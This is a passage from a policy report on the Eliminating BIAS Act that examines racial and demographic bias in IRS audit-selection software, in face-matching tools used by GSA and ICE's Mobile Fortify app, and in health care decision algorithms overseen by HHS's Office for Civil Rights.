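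The new target would also lead the IRS to audit non-Black claimants at almost four times the rate of Black claimants. IRS officials have said people with similar levels of noncompliance should face a similar risk of audit, whatever their demographic group. By that standard, the reversed gap is defensible if it reflects who owes the most, and the IRS should not aim for equal audit rates across groups.

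### How the IRS responded

In May 2023 the IRS commissioner, Danny Werfel, acknowledged the problem in a letter to Senator Ron Wyden, later an original cosponsor of the Eliminating BIAS Act. That September, Werfel told members of Congress that the agency's internal work had confirmed the study's general findings. He promised far fewer mail audits focused on refundable credits. The IRS had already changed how its scoring treated information about where children live. Werfel said it would also test two new methods of selecting returns and publish the results.

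In 2024 the IRS replaced the old scoring model. GAO reported that in a pilot, fewer audits of returns selected by the new model ended without changes, but the model also selected many people who did not respond or could not document their claims. GAO made six recommendations, including separate no-change rates that exclude nonresponse cases and guidance for finding demographic bias. The IRS accepted all six. In July 2026 GAO still listed them all as open, although its latest progress notes were from January 2025.

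In a letter published by the U.S. Treasury Department (2024), a Treasury advisory subcommittee called the changes promising but said that it, too, could not assess them thoroughly with the available data.

The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), the agency's watchdog, followed up in May 2025 with *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024*, which found that the main division responsible had started 86,521 audits of the credit that year, down 53 percent from 183,607 the year before. The IRS had no measurable goal for reducing the racial gap. It had done a preliminary analysis of the new model's selections but considered it too early to report the findings because most of the audits had not closed. After TIGTA's criticism, the IRS agreed to monitor the demographics of audit selection every year.

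Reducing the number of audits does not make the selection fairer. If the IRS halved its audits of claimants but chose returns the same way, the audit rate would fall from 3.00 to 1.50 percent for Black claimants and from 1.04 to 0.52 percent for others. The gap in percentage points would halve, but Black claimants would still face audits at 2.9 times the rate of others.

The two pilots could do more. One uses machine learning to look for errors in business expenses on claimants' returns. It works by mail, which could cut the cost of changing what audits target. The IRS expected preliminary results in June 2025. The other pilot tests a possible replacement for the Dependent Database's selection method. It was planned to start in fiscal 2025, with results due about a year later. TIGTA's report came out before either set of results was due, so it could not show whether the new methods narrow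 the gap.

Since then, the agency has lost much of the capacity it would need for harder audits. TIGTA's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2025) found that its workforce had fallen by 25 percent, and CBS News' *IRS audit revenue plunged following mass layoffs, Treasury watchdog finds* reported that audits brought in $3.5 billion less in fiscal 2025. Cohn's *IRS improper payments on tax credits increased last year* (2026) reported that the improper payment rate on refundable credits rose from 21.9 to 26.5 percent, or about $28.1 billion. Having fewer auditors and more improper payments gives the IRS good reason to return to cheap mail audits of credit claims.

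In September 2026, Hood reported in *IRS tax audits hit the richest — and the poorest* that audits still fell overwhelmingly on those two groups and that middle-income earners were the least likely to be audited. In *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (2022), Emily Black and colleagues had also found audits concentrated at the lowest incomes, even though underreporting becomes more common as income rises.

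### What the bill's office could have done

The bill would almost certainly cover this software, because the scoring models use machine learning and an audit can delay a federal benefit or take it away.

It is less clear who would run the test, especially if a single Treasury office covered the IRS. The IRS research division already has the data and already estimates taxpayers' race, so it could do the calculations while the civil rights office chose the questions and checked the methods. The bill gives the office no right to data, so this arrangement would depend on the division's cooperation.

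To repeat the study, the office would need names, addresses, audit records and the random research audits. It would also need a sample of people whose race it knew, such as the North Carolina voters, to check its estimates of race. Census records would be better than estimates, but GAO notes that confidentiality laws limit what the Census Bureau and the IRS can share. GAO has asked Congress to consider changing those laws, but the bill would not change them.

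The office should keep race estimates out of the software that selects returns for audit, since using them there would mean treating people differently because of their apparent race. Werfel told Wyden that the IRS had used the estimates only to analyze past audits and would not use them to choose whom to audit.

Some useful checks need no race data. GAO found that certain risk scores in the Dependent Database varied by sex and had not changed since 2001. A technologist could have found this by reading the rules. In 2021 TIGTA reported disproportionately many audits of the credit in Alabama, Georgia, Louisiana, Mississippi and Tennessee. That finding could have prompted a closer look at race. Income level is also a protected characteristic under the bill, and the IRS has the income reported on every return, so the office could measure audit rates by income without having to estimate it.

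The same data could reveal racial disparities beyond audits. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (2023) applies a different estimation method to the mortgage interest deduction, a tax break that may favor racial groups with high rates of home ownership.

A good report to Congress would give the range for the racial gap, explain how the target contributes to it, and compare the costs of the alternatives. It would also say whether the gap had narrowed since the last report, a question the IRS could not yet answer for TIGTA in 2025. But the bill requires no measurements, so the office could leave out the gap and write only that the IRS does not use race and that two pilots are under way.

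The recommendations could be the most useful part of the report, because the IRS can't fix every cause itself. Congress writes the rules on who may claim a child and decides how much money the IRS has for complex audits. But as Elzayn and colleagues point out, no law requires the IRS to put wrongly claimed credits ahead of other errors, so it could change what its audits target without waiting for Congress.

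## Face matching at the General Services Administration and at ICE

The IRS does not collect data on taxpayers' race, so it had to estimate it. An agency that buys face-matching software can test it more directly by recruiting people, asking their race and age, and counting how often the software makes errors on people in each group. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for the rest of the government, did this in 2023 and 2024. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) gave its agents a face-matching app, Mobile Fortify, in May 2025. Eight months later, ICE still described the app's pre-deployment testing as in progress.

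### Two kinds of matching and two kinds of error

Face-matching software scores how similar two images are and reports a match if the score passes a threshold. In one-to-one matching, it checks a claimed identity against a single photo. For example, when a woman applies online for food aid, the software might compare her selfie with the photo on her driver's license. In a one-to-many search, the software compares a face with every image in a database, called a gallery, to identify the person.

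Either process can produce a false non-match, where the software fails to match two images of the same person, or a false match, where it matches images of two different people.

For the woman applying for food aid, a false non-match could delay or block benefits she is entitled to, while a false match could let a thief with her stolen license claim them in her name. When an immigration agent searches a gallery, a false match could link a US citizen to a stranger's deportation order, and a false non-match could keep the agent from finding the record showing that someone is in the country legally.

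A higher threshold reduces false matches but increases false non-matches. An agency has to choose which error it would rather risk, and it needs to measure both to know whether its choice harms some groups more than others.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) measures both for algorithms that companies submit, using border, visa and mugshot images. It published a report on demographic effects in 2019, and now continually updates results online, broken down by country of origin, age and gender. *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues, 2024) summarizes the wider research. Concern grew after a 2018 study found that software for guessing people's gender made more mistakes with darker-skinned women. Later work on face matching often found worse results for women, especially those with dark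 skin, and for the youngest people. But the groups affected varied by algorithm, and some algorithms showed no difference.

An agency therefore needs results for the exact algorithm it plans to use. Even those results are incomplete, because NIST does not test the rest of the product, such as the on-screen instructions or the check that a license is genuine.

### The General Services Administration's test

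In 2019 OMB told agencies to follow a NIST standard for verifying identity. Face matching is one way to meet the standard without making people travel to an office. GSA wanted to know whether remote checks would create unforeseen barriers for some groups, so it worked with university researchers to test complete commercial products. Three of the study's nine authors worked for GSA.

The agency recruited participants through local outreach, social media and survey panels, and 3,991 people completed the study between August 2023 and April 2024. They reported their age, gender, race or ethnicity, and skin tone. They then tested five products in random order, using their own phones to photograph an identity card and take a selfie for each one. The researchers did not tell them whether they had passed.

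The study counted how often each product rejected a genuine person for any reason, including a failed face match, a blurry photo, a problem with the card, or a failed "liveness" check. A liveness check is supposed to confirm that a real person, not a picture, is in front of the camera.

With 13 demographic groups, a few would probably look unusual by chance. To allow for this, Fatima and colleagues redrew the sample at random 1,000 times and recorded the largest change in any group's rejection rate each time. They used these changes to set a margin for each product, and classed a product as inequitable if any group's rate differed from the average by more than that margin. They also replaced the companies' names with animal names.

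| Product | Genuine people rejected | Margin (percentage points) | Groups outside the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marmot | 10.5% | ±4.5 | None |
| Badger | 14.3% | ±7.9 | None |
| Wombat | 14.6% | ±4.9 | Asian American and Pacific Islander (rejected less often) |
| Dingo | 15.8% | ±5.5 | Black, and people with the darkest skin tones (rejected more often) |
| Hedgehog | 53.1% | ±8.2 | None |

Dingo rejected more than 21 percent of Black participants and more than 21 percent of participants with the darkest skin tones. Wombat rejected fewer than 10 percent of Asian American and Pacific Islander participants.

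Staying within the margin doesn't prove that a product treats groups equally. Badger could have rejected 22 percent of one group, about one and a half times its average, and still passed. The margins were wide partly because some groups were small. The group with the darkest skin had only 576 participants. Hedgehog, Wombat and Badger all came close to their upper limits for that group, so Dingo may not be an isolated case. But these results are not fully independent, because the same people used the same phones for every product.

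Hedgehog, by contrast, passed the equity test even though it rejected more than half of all genuine users. Under the 2026 text of the Eliminating BIAS Act, a civil rights office could leave such a product out of its sections on mitigation and recommendations, because it rejected genuine users at similar rates across groups.

The study probably underestimates rejections, since it excluded people who dropped out, some of whom may have struggled with the technology. It also did not measure false matches, so a product could have done well by accepting impostors too easily. To discourage suppliers from tuning their products to accept everyone, the researchers included some known fraudulent attempts, but they left these out of the results.

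Fatima and colleagues point out that the alternatives have drawbacks too. Visiting an office is less convenient, and checks based on birth dates and Social Security numbers are more open to fraud. That is a reasonable argument for offering face matching as one option, but a poor one for making it the only option. At the rate measured in the study, Marmot, the best product, would reject about 105,000 of every million genuine applicants.

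The results give GSA good grounds for choosing Marmot over Dingo, but other agencies can't use the published paper to do the same because they don't know which companies make them. The bill's working group of civil rights offices could help if GSA were willing to share the companies' names.

### How Mobile Fortify works

ICE's app collects face images, fingerprints taken by camera, and photos of identity documents. It sends them to Customs and Border Protection (CBP), which developed the app and runs the matching software with technology from the company NEC. CBP's systems compare the images with existing records and send possible matches, with biographical details, to the agent's phone. The app also reads text from identity documents for further checks.

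DHS's *Mobile Fortify*, ICE's entry in the AI use case inventory, gives 20 May 2025 as the date the app went into operation. The department's civil rights staff were then under orders to stop work. The news site 404 Media made the app public on 26 June, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project. In a leaked email, all staff in ICE's deportation branch were told to use the app to identify people "whose identity ICE officers do not know". Agents were therefore meant to run one-to-many searches, which GSA's study did not test.

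Homeland Security had earlier taken a more cautious approach with a biometric system that Congress authorized to track noncitizens entering and leaving the country. Biometric Update, a trade publication, reports that the system went through years of pilots, rulemaking and privacy review before its use at airports and other ports of entry. CBP limited how long it kept the data and let US citizens opt out if documents could confirm their identity.

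Mobile Fortify got a much lighter review. According to Biometric Update, Homeland Security starts with a privacy threshold analysis to decide whether a new system needs a full privacy impact assessment. In a November 2025 coalition letter, the privacy advocacy group EPIC (2025) noted that an assessment was required under the app's threshold analysis. But privacy officers at ICE and CBP decided that "existing privacy documentation is sufficient", and ICE did not produce an assessment specifically for the app. The bill's civil rights offices could also rely on existing documentation, because the bill does not require a separate review of each algorithm.

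### False matches in a gallery of 1.2 billion images

The app draws on government databases that hold more than 1.2 billion face images, according to Bloomberg News' *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026). Bloomberg also reported that agents pulled images while detaining American protesters and suspected undocumented immigrants.

A search of this size can produce many false matches even if the software is extremely accurate. If *p* is the chance that one comparison with a stranger's photo gives a false match, and the gallery has *N* images, the chance of at least one false match is:

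$$P=1-(1-p)^N$$

Suppose that ICE scans people who have no photo in the gallery, so every match is wrong. If *p* is 1 in 10 billion for one demographic group, searching 1.2 billion images would produce an average of 0.12 false matches per search, and about 11 percent of the people scanned would get at least one. If *p* is ten times as high for a second group, or 1 in 1 billion, the average would rise to 1.2 and the share of people falsely matched to about 70 percent.

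Nobody would notice this difference in a one-to-one check, because even the second group would have only one false match per billion attempts by impostors.

These error rates are invented, and the real risk could be much lower or higher. The formula treats comparisons as independent, although relatives look alike and one person may have several photos in the gallery. ICE may also search only part of the databases, and an agent can reject a possible match. But the example shows why the department should have to produce the size of the gallery it searches, the threshold it uses, and the false match rate for each group at that threshold.

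Human review may not catch a wrong match. In 2024 police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio for check fraud after a face recognition match. Prosecutors dropped the charges the following year, when he showed that he had not been at the bank. According to his complaint, department policy treated matches only as leads, but the detective did not properly verify this one. In November 2026 a federal judge let his lawsuit proceed (ID Tech, *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed*, 2026). The judge said the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI".

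The ruling is an early one about a criminal arrest and does not involve ICE. But an ICE agent on the street may have only minutes to verify a match, far less time than a detective investigating a bad check.

### What the inventory disclosed about testing

Homeland Security published ICE's inventory entry in late January 2026. It classed Mobile Fortify as high-impact and as already deployed, and described each of these safeguards as still in progress:

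- pre-deployment testing
- the AI impact assessment
- independent review
- monitoring protocols
- a fail-safe to limit harm
- an appeal process
- feedback from users

The entry's answer on operator training repeats its answer on monitoring protocols, which looks like a mistake. Its answer on potential impacts is that the impact assessment will identify them.

ICE also wrote that it "did not train, test, or evaluate" the matching models, and referred readers to CBP's entry. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* reported that CBP also listed the app as high-impact. It is reasonable for one bureau to use models that another runs, but ICE would still need to test the app under the conditions its own agents face, because the models could work well in the controlled lighting of an airport and worse on a dark street.

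ICE answered "None" in the field for demographic variables. The IRS's audit software did not use race either, and in both cases the absence of such variables is not evidence about error rates.

ICE did not necessarily break White House rules by launching the app before finishing the tests, because the launch fell between the withdrawal of Biden's AI memo and the April 2026 deadline for the safeguards in Trump's memo. Biden's memo would almost certainly have required ICE to compare the app's performance across demographic groups before launching it, unless an official granted a waiver.

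Homeland Security updated its inventory in July, three months after that deadline. FedScoop found that the department had generally completed the risk sections for high-impact uses. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a policy group, asked what had been happening with the tools between April and July.

In the July update, ICE moved its license plate reader back to pilot status, which can exempt it from the safeguards, although the department had said the reader became operational in September 2025. ICE also deleted the answers about safeguards. The department downgraded a visa database that uses face recognition to detect fraud, arguing that its output is not a principal basis for any decision. An agency could try the same argument for Mobile Fortify by pointing out that the agent makes the final decision. But ICE tells agents to use the app when they don't know who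 someone is, so a match may be their main reason for believing that the person is in the country illegally.

### The department's case and the Illinois lawsuit

The department says in the inventory entry that agents in the field often have little information and must search several separate systems to identify someone. According to ICE, the app makes this faster and supports immigration enforcement, investigations and the protection of victims.

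Speed can also benefit the person an agent has stopped. Someone with legal status who has left their papers at home might be free to go within minutes if the app identifies them correctly. That benefit depends on the app's accuracy, which is another reason to publish test results.

Illinois and the city of Chicago sued Homeland Security, ICE and CBP on 12 January 2026 over the immigration surge that had begun in Chicago four months earlier. The Illinois Attorney General's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) challenges several policies, including one on "biometric scanning". Biometric Update reports that the plaintiffs argue Homeland Security abandoned its earlier limits when it moved the technology from ports of entry to city streets. The plaintiffs claimed violations of the Constitution and administrative law, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's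 *State of Illinois v. Department of Homeland Security*. Tricia McLaughlin, then the department's spokeswoman, called the suit "baseless".

Judge Sara Ellis dismissed the case on 30 November 2026 without deciding whether the scanning was legal. Raw Story's *Judge turns Trump court victory on its head* (2026) quotes her finding that the surge "had largely died down" by the time the plaintiffs sued, so they could not show the required threat of future harm. She wrote that the decision did not condone the government's actions.

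The state and city have until 1 February 2027 to file a new complaint. According to a Chicago Sun-Times report quoted by Miller (2026) in *Isabel's afternoon roundup*, Ellis urged them to focus on policies that directly affect them and that agents are still enforcing at the time of filing. A narrower challenge to face scanning might fit that advice if they can show that agents still scan people in Illinois.

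Homeland Security has been extending face recognition to local police. In June 2026, *ICE's Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* (Cox, 2026) reported that ICE planned to offer potentially more than a thousand agencies an app that checks immigration status. Two weeks later, *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app* (Anderson, 2026) reported that some officers already had it. The Eliminating BIAS Act would not require local police to have civil rights offices, but Homeland Security's office would have to report on the app because a federal agency supplies it.

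### Representative Thompson's bill to limit the app

Bennie Thompson of Mississippi, the top Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, introduced a bill in January 2026 to restrict Mobile Fortify directly. The bill would limit this app and similar ones to checking identities at ports of entry and require the government to destroy the biometric data within 12 hours, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Tech Bills of the Week*. Thompson called the technology "unproven and biased".

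Calling the app "unproven" was fair, since ICE's own inventory entry described the testing as unfinished. Calling it "biased" is plausible, but establishing that would require error rates for each group. Thompson's bill would make agents stop using the app on the street even if it were equally accurate for everyone. That is an advantage for people who object to street scanning in principle, but the bill would also end uses that many of them might accept, such as identifying a trafficking victim who has no documents.

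The 12-hour limit protects privacy but could make errors harder to study. To calculate the app's false match rate, a civil rights office would need to know which scans produced a match and whether each match was correct. If both bills became law, Congress could let agencies keep those results while requiring them to destroy the face images and fingerprints.

### What the reports to Congress would have revealed

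The Eliminating BIAS Act would almost certainly cover both agencies. GSA bought machine-learning products that could affect access to federal programs, and Homeland Security uses face matching in a federal program that can lead to someone's detention.

A GSA civil rights office could have based its report on the study, which already covers risks to particular groups and a step toward reducing them. But the bill doesn't require measurements, so the office could also have left out the rejection rates.

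To report honestly, Homeland Security would have had to disclose that the app existed and that few of its safeguards were complete. The department could still have left out the number of scans, the false match rate and any wrongful detentions.

One advantage of a single office for the whole department is that it would have had to describe the models and their use together. If ICE and CBP each had its own office, ICE's could have referred Congress to CBP for the test results, much as ICE's inventory entry does.

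The bill's protected characteristics include immigration status and biometric information, which would have caused the same problem here as income level does in food aid. The office would have had to distinguish enforcement that the law requires from errors that affect some groups more than others.

Timing would have further limited the report's value. If the 2023 version of the bill had become law on 1 January 2024, Homeland Security's first report would have been due by 1 January 2025, more than four months before Mobile Fortify went live. The second would not have been due until 1 January 2027, more than 19 months after the launch. By then the Chicago surge would have ended, and ICE would have begun sharing face recognition with local police.

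If a report had happened to be due a few weeks after the launch, Congress might have learned of the app at about the same time as 404 Media's readers, and could have asked for test results before the surge.

The two-year cycle is better suited to decisions like GSA's. Recruiting and testing participants for its study alone took eight months, and agencies may use an identity-check product for years. For tools like Mobile Fortify, the bill would need a separate duty to notify Congress before an agency first uses a high-risk algorithm on the public. The notice would give error rates by group or admit in writing that nobody has measured them. In an emergency, the agency could send it up to 30 days after launch. Under that exception, the notice for Mobile Fortify would have been due by 19 June 2025, a week before the leaked email revealed the app to the public.

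## Health care algorithms and the civil rights office that oversees them

The IRS, the General Services Administration and ICE chose software for the government's own work, but the bill also covers agencies that only fund or regulate other people's algorithms. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) pays and regulates hospitals and insurers whose software helps decide who gets care. Its Office for Civil Rights already has more power over that software than the bill would give any office. Since May 2025, hospitals and insurers have been specifically required to look for tools that could discriminate, but there is no public sign that the office has enforced this requirement.

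### An algorithm that predicted costs instead of illness

Many health systems run programs that give extra care to patients with complex needs. Places are limited, so software helps choose the patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied one widely used commercial product. The paper cites industry estimates that health systems and insurers apply tools of this kind to about 200 million Americans a year.

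The software gave each patient a risk score. According to a summary on the Longterm Wiki, a score at or above the 97th percentile automatically identified a patient for the program. Patients between the 55th and 96th percentiles might get a place, depending on their doctors' advice. The researchers found that Black patients were much sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 26 percent more chronic illnesses on average.

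The cause was what the software was built to predict, as it largely was at the IRS. The software predicted how much a patient's care would cost, and the program used that prediction to measure how ill the patient was. Suppose two women have equally severe diabetes and heart disease. One sees specialists regularly, and her care costs $15,000 a year. The other lives far from a clinic and misses appointments, so hers costs $9,000. Software could predict both bills perfectly and still rank the first woman as needier. Black patients had less access to care on average, so health systems spent less on them than on equally ill white patients.

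Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients getting extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. That figure assumes that Black and white patients with the same score would be equally ill, which changing what the algorithm predicts might not achieve by itself. Still, a later paper, *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, credits the 2019 study with showing that a more direct measure of medical need makes the selection of patients fairer and more accurate.

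*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that the study covered one algorithm at one academic medical center, and that the researchers warned the results might not apply elsewhere. They also called the product typical of the industry's approach. Other hospitals that select patients by predicted cost therefore have good reason to check for the same problem, though their gaps could be larger or smaller.

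### Why ordinary testing would miss it

The model predicted cost equally accurately for Black and white patients, so comparing its accuracy by race would not have exposed the problem. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that the model would have passed conventional validation, because cost is easy to measure and the model predicted it well. To find the problem, a reviewer would have had to ask whether cost was the right thing to predict.

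Researchers have since looked for ways to catch this mistake with less data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* tests a method called AEquity on a sample of 1,024 patients, about 3 percent of the available records, with equal numbers of Black and white patients. It compares three possible targets: total costs, avoidable costs and active chronic conditions. The paper reports that this small sample was enough to identify the least biased target.

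That would be useful to a civil rights office, which could ask a hospital for a sample instead of its full records. But the researchers already knew that cost was a biased target, and a known problem is easier to find than a new one. The method can only compare targets that someone has thought to include.

### The 2024 rule on decision tools

Section 1557 of the 2010 Affordable Care Act bans discrimination based on race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programs that receive federal money. In May 2024, HHS published a rule that applies the ban to "patient care decision support tools". The term covers any tool used to support clinical decisions, from AI to paper flowcharts. It includes insurers' software for approving treatment, but not billing, fraud detection or scheduling tools unrelated to clinical decisions.

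The rule applies to hospitals, doctors and insurers that take federal money, as well as state insurance exchanges and HHS's own health programs. The law firm DLA Piper (2024) notes that any provider receiving Medicare payments must comply. HHS had not previously counted payments from Medicare Part B, which covers doctors' visits, as federal assistance. Now that it does, the rule also covers doctors who receive no other federal funding.

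These organizations have three duties:

- **No discrimination:** since 5 July 2024, they must not discriminate through their use of a decision tool.
- **Identification:** since 1 May 2025, they must make reasonable, continuing efforts to find tools with inputs that measure race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability.
- **Mitigation:** since the same date, they must make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination from each tool they identify.

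In judging whether an effort to identify tools is reasonable, the office may consider an organization's size and resources, whether it used the tool as the developer intended, what the developer disclosed, and whether the organization has a process for checking its tools. It expects more from a large hospital with an IT department than from a small practice.

The HHS Office for Civil Rights' January 2025 letter, *Ensuring Nondiscrimination Through the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Technologies*, suggests voluntary steps. A hospital could ask suppliers about a tool's inputs, read medical journals, let staff override the tool, or audit how it performs on real patients.

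The identification duty is poorly suited to the health-cost algorithm. HHS decided not to make hospitals look for every indirect measure of a protected trait, because there are too many. DLA Piper criticized the rule for not directly addressing implicit bias. But HHS expects age to be a common input in decision tools. If a cost-based tool uses age, the hospital must identify the tool and then mitigate any discrimination that results from the tool's use, including racial discrimination. HHS also listed spending-based algorithms among the problems raised during its consultation, so a hospital would struggle to argue that nobody could have known about the problem.

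### The kidney formula

The rule works better when race is an explicit input. Doctors estimate kidney function from the amount of creatinine, a waste product, in a patient's blood. A higher estimate means healthier kidneys. One formula raises the estimate for Black patients because researchers had associated being Black with higher creatinine levels.

In a hypothetical example, the formula multiplies a Black patient's estimate by 1.2, and a transplant program accepts patients with an estimate of 20 or less. A Black patient and a white patient both have an unadjusted estimate of 18. The white patient qualifies, but the Black patient doesn't because her adjusted estimate is 21.6. Her unadjusted estimate would have to fall to about 16.7 before she could join the list.

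A hospital that uses this formula has to identify it and try to reduce the risk. It could switch to a newer formula without the race adjustment, or keep the old one and make sure Black patients do not lose referrals or places on transplant lists because of it.

This is an easy case because the medical profession had largely solved the problem before the rule existed. A task force recommended a replacement formula in 2021, and in January 2023 the national transplant network announced that it would adjust waiting times for patients affected by the old one.

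Pulse oximeters, which clip onto a finger to measure blood oxygen, can overestimate oxygen levels in patients with darker skin. One study found that these errors delayed recognition that Black COVID-19 patients needed treatment. The office's letter says hospitals may have to reduce this risk, for example by training staff to check other signs of breathing trouble. It is unclear how the identification duty would apply, because an oximeter has no input for race, so the general ban on discrimination would be a firmer basis for requiring hospitals to act.

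### Objections from hospitals and developers

Critics of the draft rule argued that hospitals don't design many of the tools they use, rarely know how those tools work and cannot audit them all. The task is certainly large. *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias* quotes one insurer or other payer as saying that it used algorithms "in almost every aspect of our business".

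HHS answered that the rule requires only reasonable efforts and does not make hospitals obtain a developer's training data. It said a hospital with reason to suspect a problem should check public sources or ask the developer. A separate HHS rule makes developers of certified health record software tell users whether certain tools rely on traits such as race. HHS's answer works well for the kidney formula but less well for the cost algorithm, because a hospital could know every input and still miss the problem with what the algorithm predicts.

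Some commenters wanted developers to share the liability, and one suggested protecting hospitals that use a tool as intended. HHS rejected both ideas, though using a tool as intended can count in a hospital's favor. It reasoned that each organization receiving federal money is responsible for its own conduct. This makes sense because the hospital decides what to do with a tool's score. But a developer that isn't subject to Section 1557 has no duty under the rule, even if it could fix a flaw in its tool for all its customers at once.

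Other critics preferred to leave the matter to existing law or to develop a risk-based framework with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews medical devices. HHS replied that bias can appear after approval, when hospitals use a device in real conditions. Device review can also miss tools like the kidney formula, which a doctor can apply without buying a device.

Doctors' workload was another concern. HHS promised to take an organization's resources into account and declined to prescribe particular safeguards. Small clinics benefit from that flexibility, but they have little way of knowing how much effort is enough. Published enforcement decisions would help them judge.

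### What has happened since the rule took effect

In October 2025, a federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the 2024 rule that extended the definition of sex discrimination to include gender identity. The court did not strike down the section on decision tools, and HHS confirmed in a June notice in the Federal Register (2026) that the rule's other provisions "remain in force".

A Texas court also stayed at least part of the rule in August 2024. HHS still cited that order in March 2026 when it proposed changes to its complaint forms, according to PolicyRisk's *HHS Refines Civil Rights Health Complaint Forms* (2026). But after the order, the office told hospitals in its January 2025 letter that the new duties would begin that May. That letter and the June 2026 notice suggest that HHS considers the duties binding.

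The letter also seems to remain in place. The office withdrew several older guidance documents in January 2026, but the letter is not among those described in PolicyRisk's *HHS Ditches Outdated Civil Rights Docs for Simpler Rules* (2026).

The office's newsroom at HHS lists ten announcements from 23 April to 28 August 2026, and none mentions a decision tool. Four concern settlements over health privacy or data security, and one concerns reviews of five medical schools for possible discrimination. The office may have complaints or informal settlements that it has not announced, so the list doesn't prove that it has not enforced the rule. But an unannounced settlement with one hospital does little to show others what the rule requires.

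The office has changed how health systems make decisions. During the COVID-19 pandemic, it investigated complaints about state guidelines for rationing care when hospitals ran short of staff or equipment. Some flowcharts in the guidelines risked screening out disabled people without assessing them individually. The office's work led six states to revise their guidelines before any specific rule on decision tools existed.

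Those guidelines were written policies that disability groups could read, but a patient whom a care program passes over may never learn that she had a risk score. Commenters asked HHS to make hospitals tell patients about the tools they use, but HHS declined because of the cost and because hospitals change tools often. Patients also generally have only 180 days to complain. The office can start a review without a complaint, and once did so after press reports that paramedics in Florida had refused to take a Black woman to the hospital. Such reviews are probably more promising for hidden scores than waiting for complaints.

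In May 2026 HHS announced a plan to reorganize the office into three divisions. Bloomberg Government's *RFK Jr. to Reorganize Civil Rights Office With Religion Focus* (2026) lists them as conscience and religious freedom; civil rights; and health information privacy, data and cybersecurity. If most of the technical staff join the privacy division, they may do little work on discrimination cases.

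A bigger change came in July 2026, when HHS ended disparate impact liability under its rules for Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Title VI bans discrimination by race, color or national origin in federally funded programs. HHS did not ask for public comment first, according to *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* (2026) by LeadingAge, an association of nonprofit providers of services for older people. LeadingAge notes that the change applies only to Title VI. The Section 1557 rule therefore still stands, but the same office enforces both sets of rules.

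An office that looks mainly for intentional discrimination could object to the kidney formula, which explicitly treats patients differently by race. It would have much more trouble objecting to the cost algorithm, because the disparity could arise without anyone intending it. HHS says it will still consider statistics as evidence of intent, but a developer could say it chose cost simply because the data were convenient.

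The office's director, Paula Stannard, said HHS would no longer pressure doctors and hospitals to "sort people by race to satisfy a statistic". Predicting illness instead of cost requires no information about a patient's race, so her objection doesn't apply to it, though it would be a reasonable objection to adding points to every Black patient's score.

### What the bill would add to the office's powers

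The office can act against hospitals under Section 1557 and the enforcement procedures that HHS adopted from Title VI. The Eliminating BIAS Act would leave those powers unchanged and add staff, reports and a place in the Justice Department's working group.

| Power or duty | HHS civil rights office under the 2024 rule | Added by the bill |
|---|---|---|
| Investigate complaints about funded organizations | Yes | Nothing |
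| Open a review without a complaint | Yes | Nothing |
| Obtain relevant records | Yes, from funded organizations and from HHS | Nothing |
| Act on violations | Can begin to cut off federal money or refer the case to the Justice Department | Nothing |
| Employ technical experts on discrimination | No requirement | Required |
| Report to Congress on algorithms | No requirement | Within a year of enactment, then every two years |

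The bill's experts could be most useful in this kind of office. A technologist might read about a biased care program and recommend a review. The office could then obtain a sample of patients' scores and medical records, and the technologist could test whether Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. If a hospital refused to fix a serious problem, it could lose its federal funding. Cutting off that money could hurt the patients the office was trying to protect, so the office would mainly use the threat to reach a settlement.

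The report to Congress would be harder to write because it would have to describe covered algorithms across HHS's area of responsibility, including those in hospitals, and the department has no complete list of them. Its AI inventory leaves out hospitals' tools. Commenters suggested that hospitals report to the office every year on their algorithms, but HHS did not adopt the idea. The office could survey a few hundred hospitals, and the bill would be stronger if it authorized the office to require answers.

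The kidney formula might not appear in the report, because a short equation is probably too simple to be a covered algorithm unless the statistical work behind it qualifies. HHS's rule avoids this problem by covering tools of any complexity.

But because the bill covers discriminatory effects, the office's experts could tell Congress about something like the cost algorithm even if its leaders had decided not to pursue it. Those leaders would control what the experts worked on, though, so a candid report would be far from certain.

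### Other agencies that fund or regulate algorithms

Even within HHS, responsibility for health care algorithms is divided. The FDA reviews medical devices, another office sets standards for health record software, and the Medicare agency bars private Medicare plans from using software that ignores a patient's individual circumstances to deny care. A single civil rights office would need information from all three to give Congress a full account. Section 1557 gives HHS's office a right to records about discrimination in the department's health programs, but the bill would give other departments' offices no such right.

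Title VI gives other agencies some power over the organizations they fund. If a school district used a federal grant to buy software that assigned tutoring places, the Education Department could investigate the district for racial discrimination. Title VI does not cover age, sex or disability, so the department would need other laws to investigate discrimination on those grounds. Several agencies have also followed Trump's order to remove disparate impact from their Title VI rules.

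An agency that regulates companies without funding them needs another source of authority, such as a fair lending law for banks. An advisory body such as the Administrative Conference of the United States could hire the experts the bill requires but would still have no power to make anyone change an algorithm.

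## Supporters, objections and progress in Congress

Members of Congress have introduced the Eliminating BIAS Act in three separate years, but it has never left committee. All its sponsors have been Democrats. Their party won both chambers in November 2026, which improves the bill's chances of a hearing, but President Trump can veto it until January 2029.

### Three introductions

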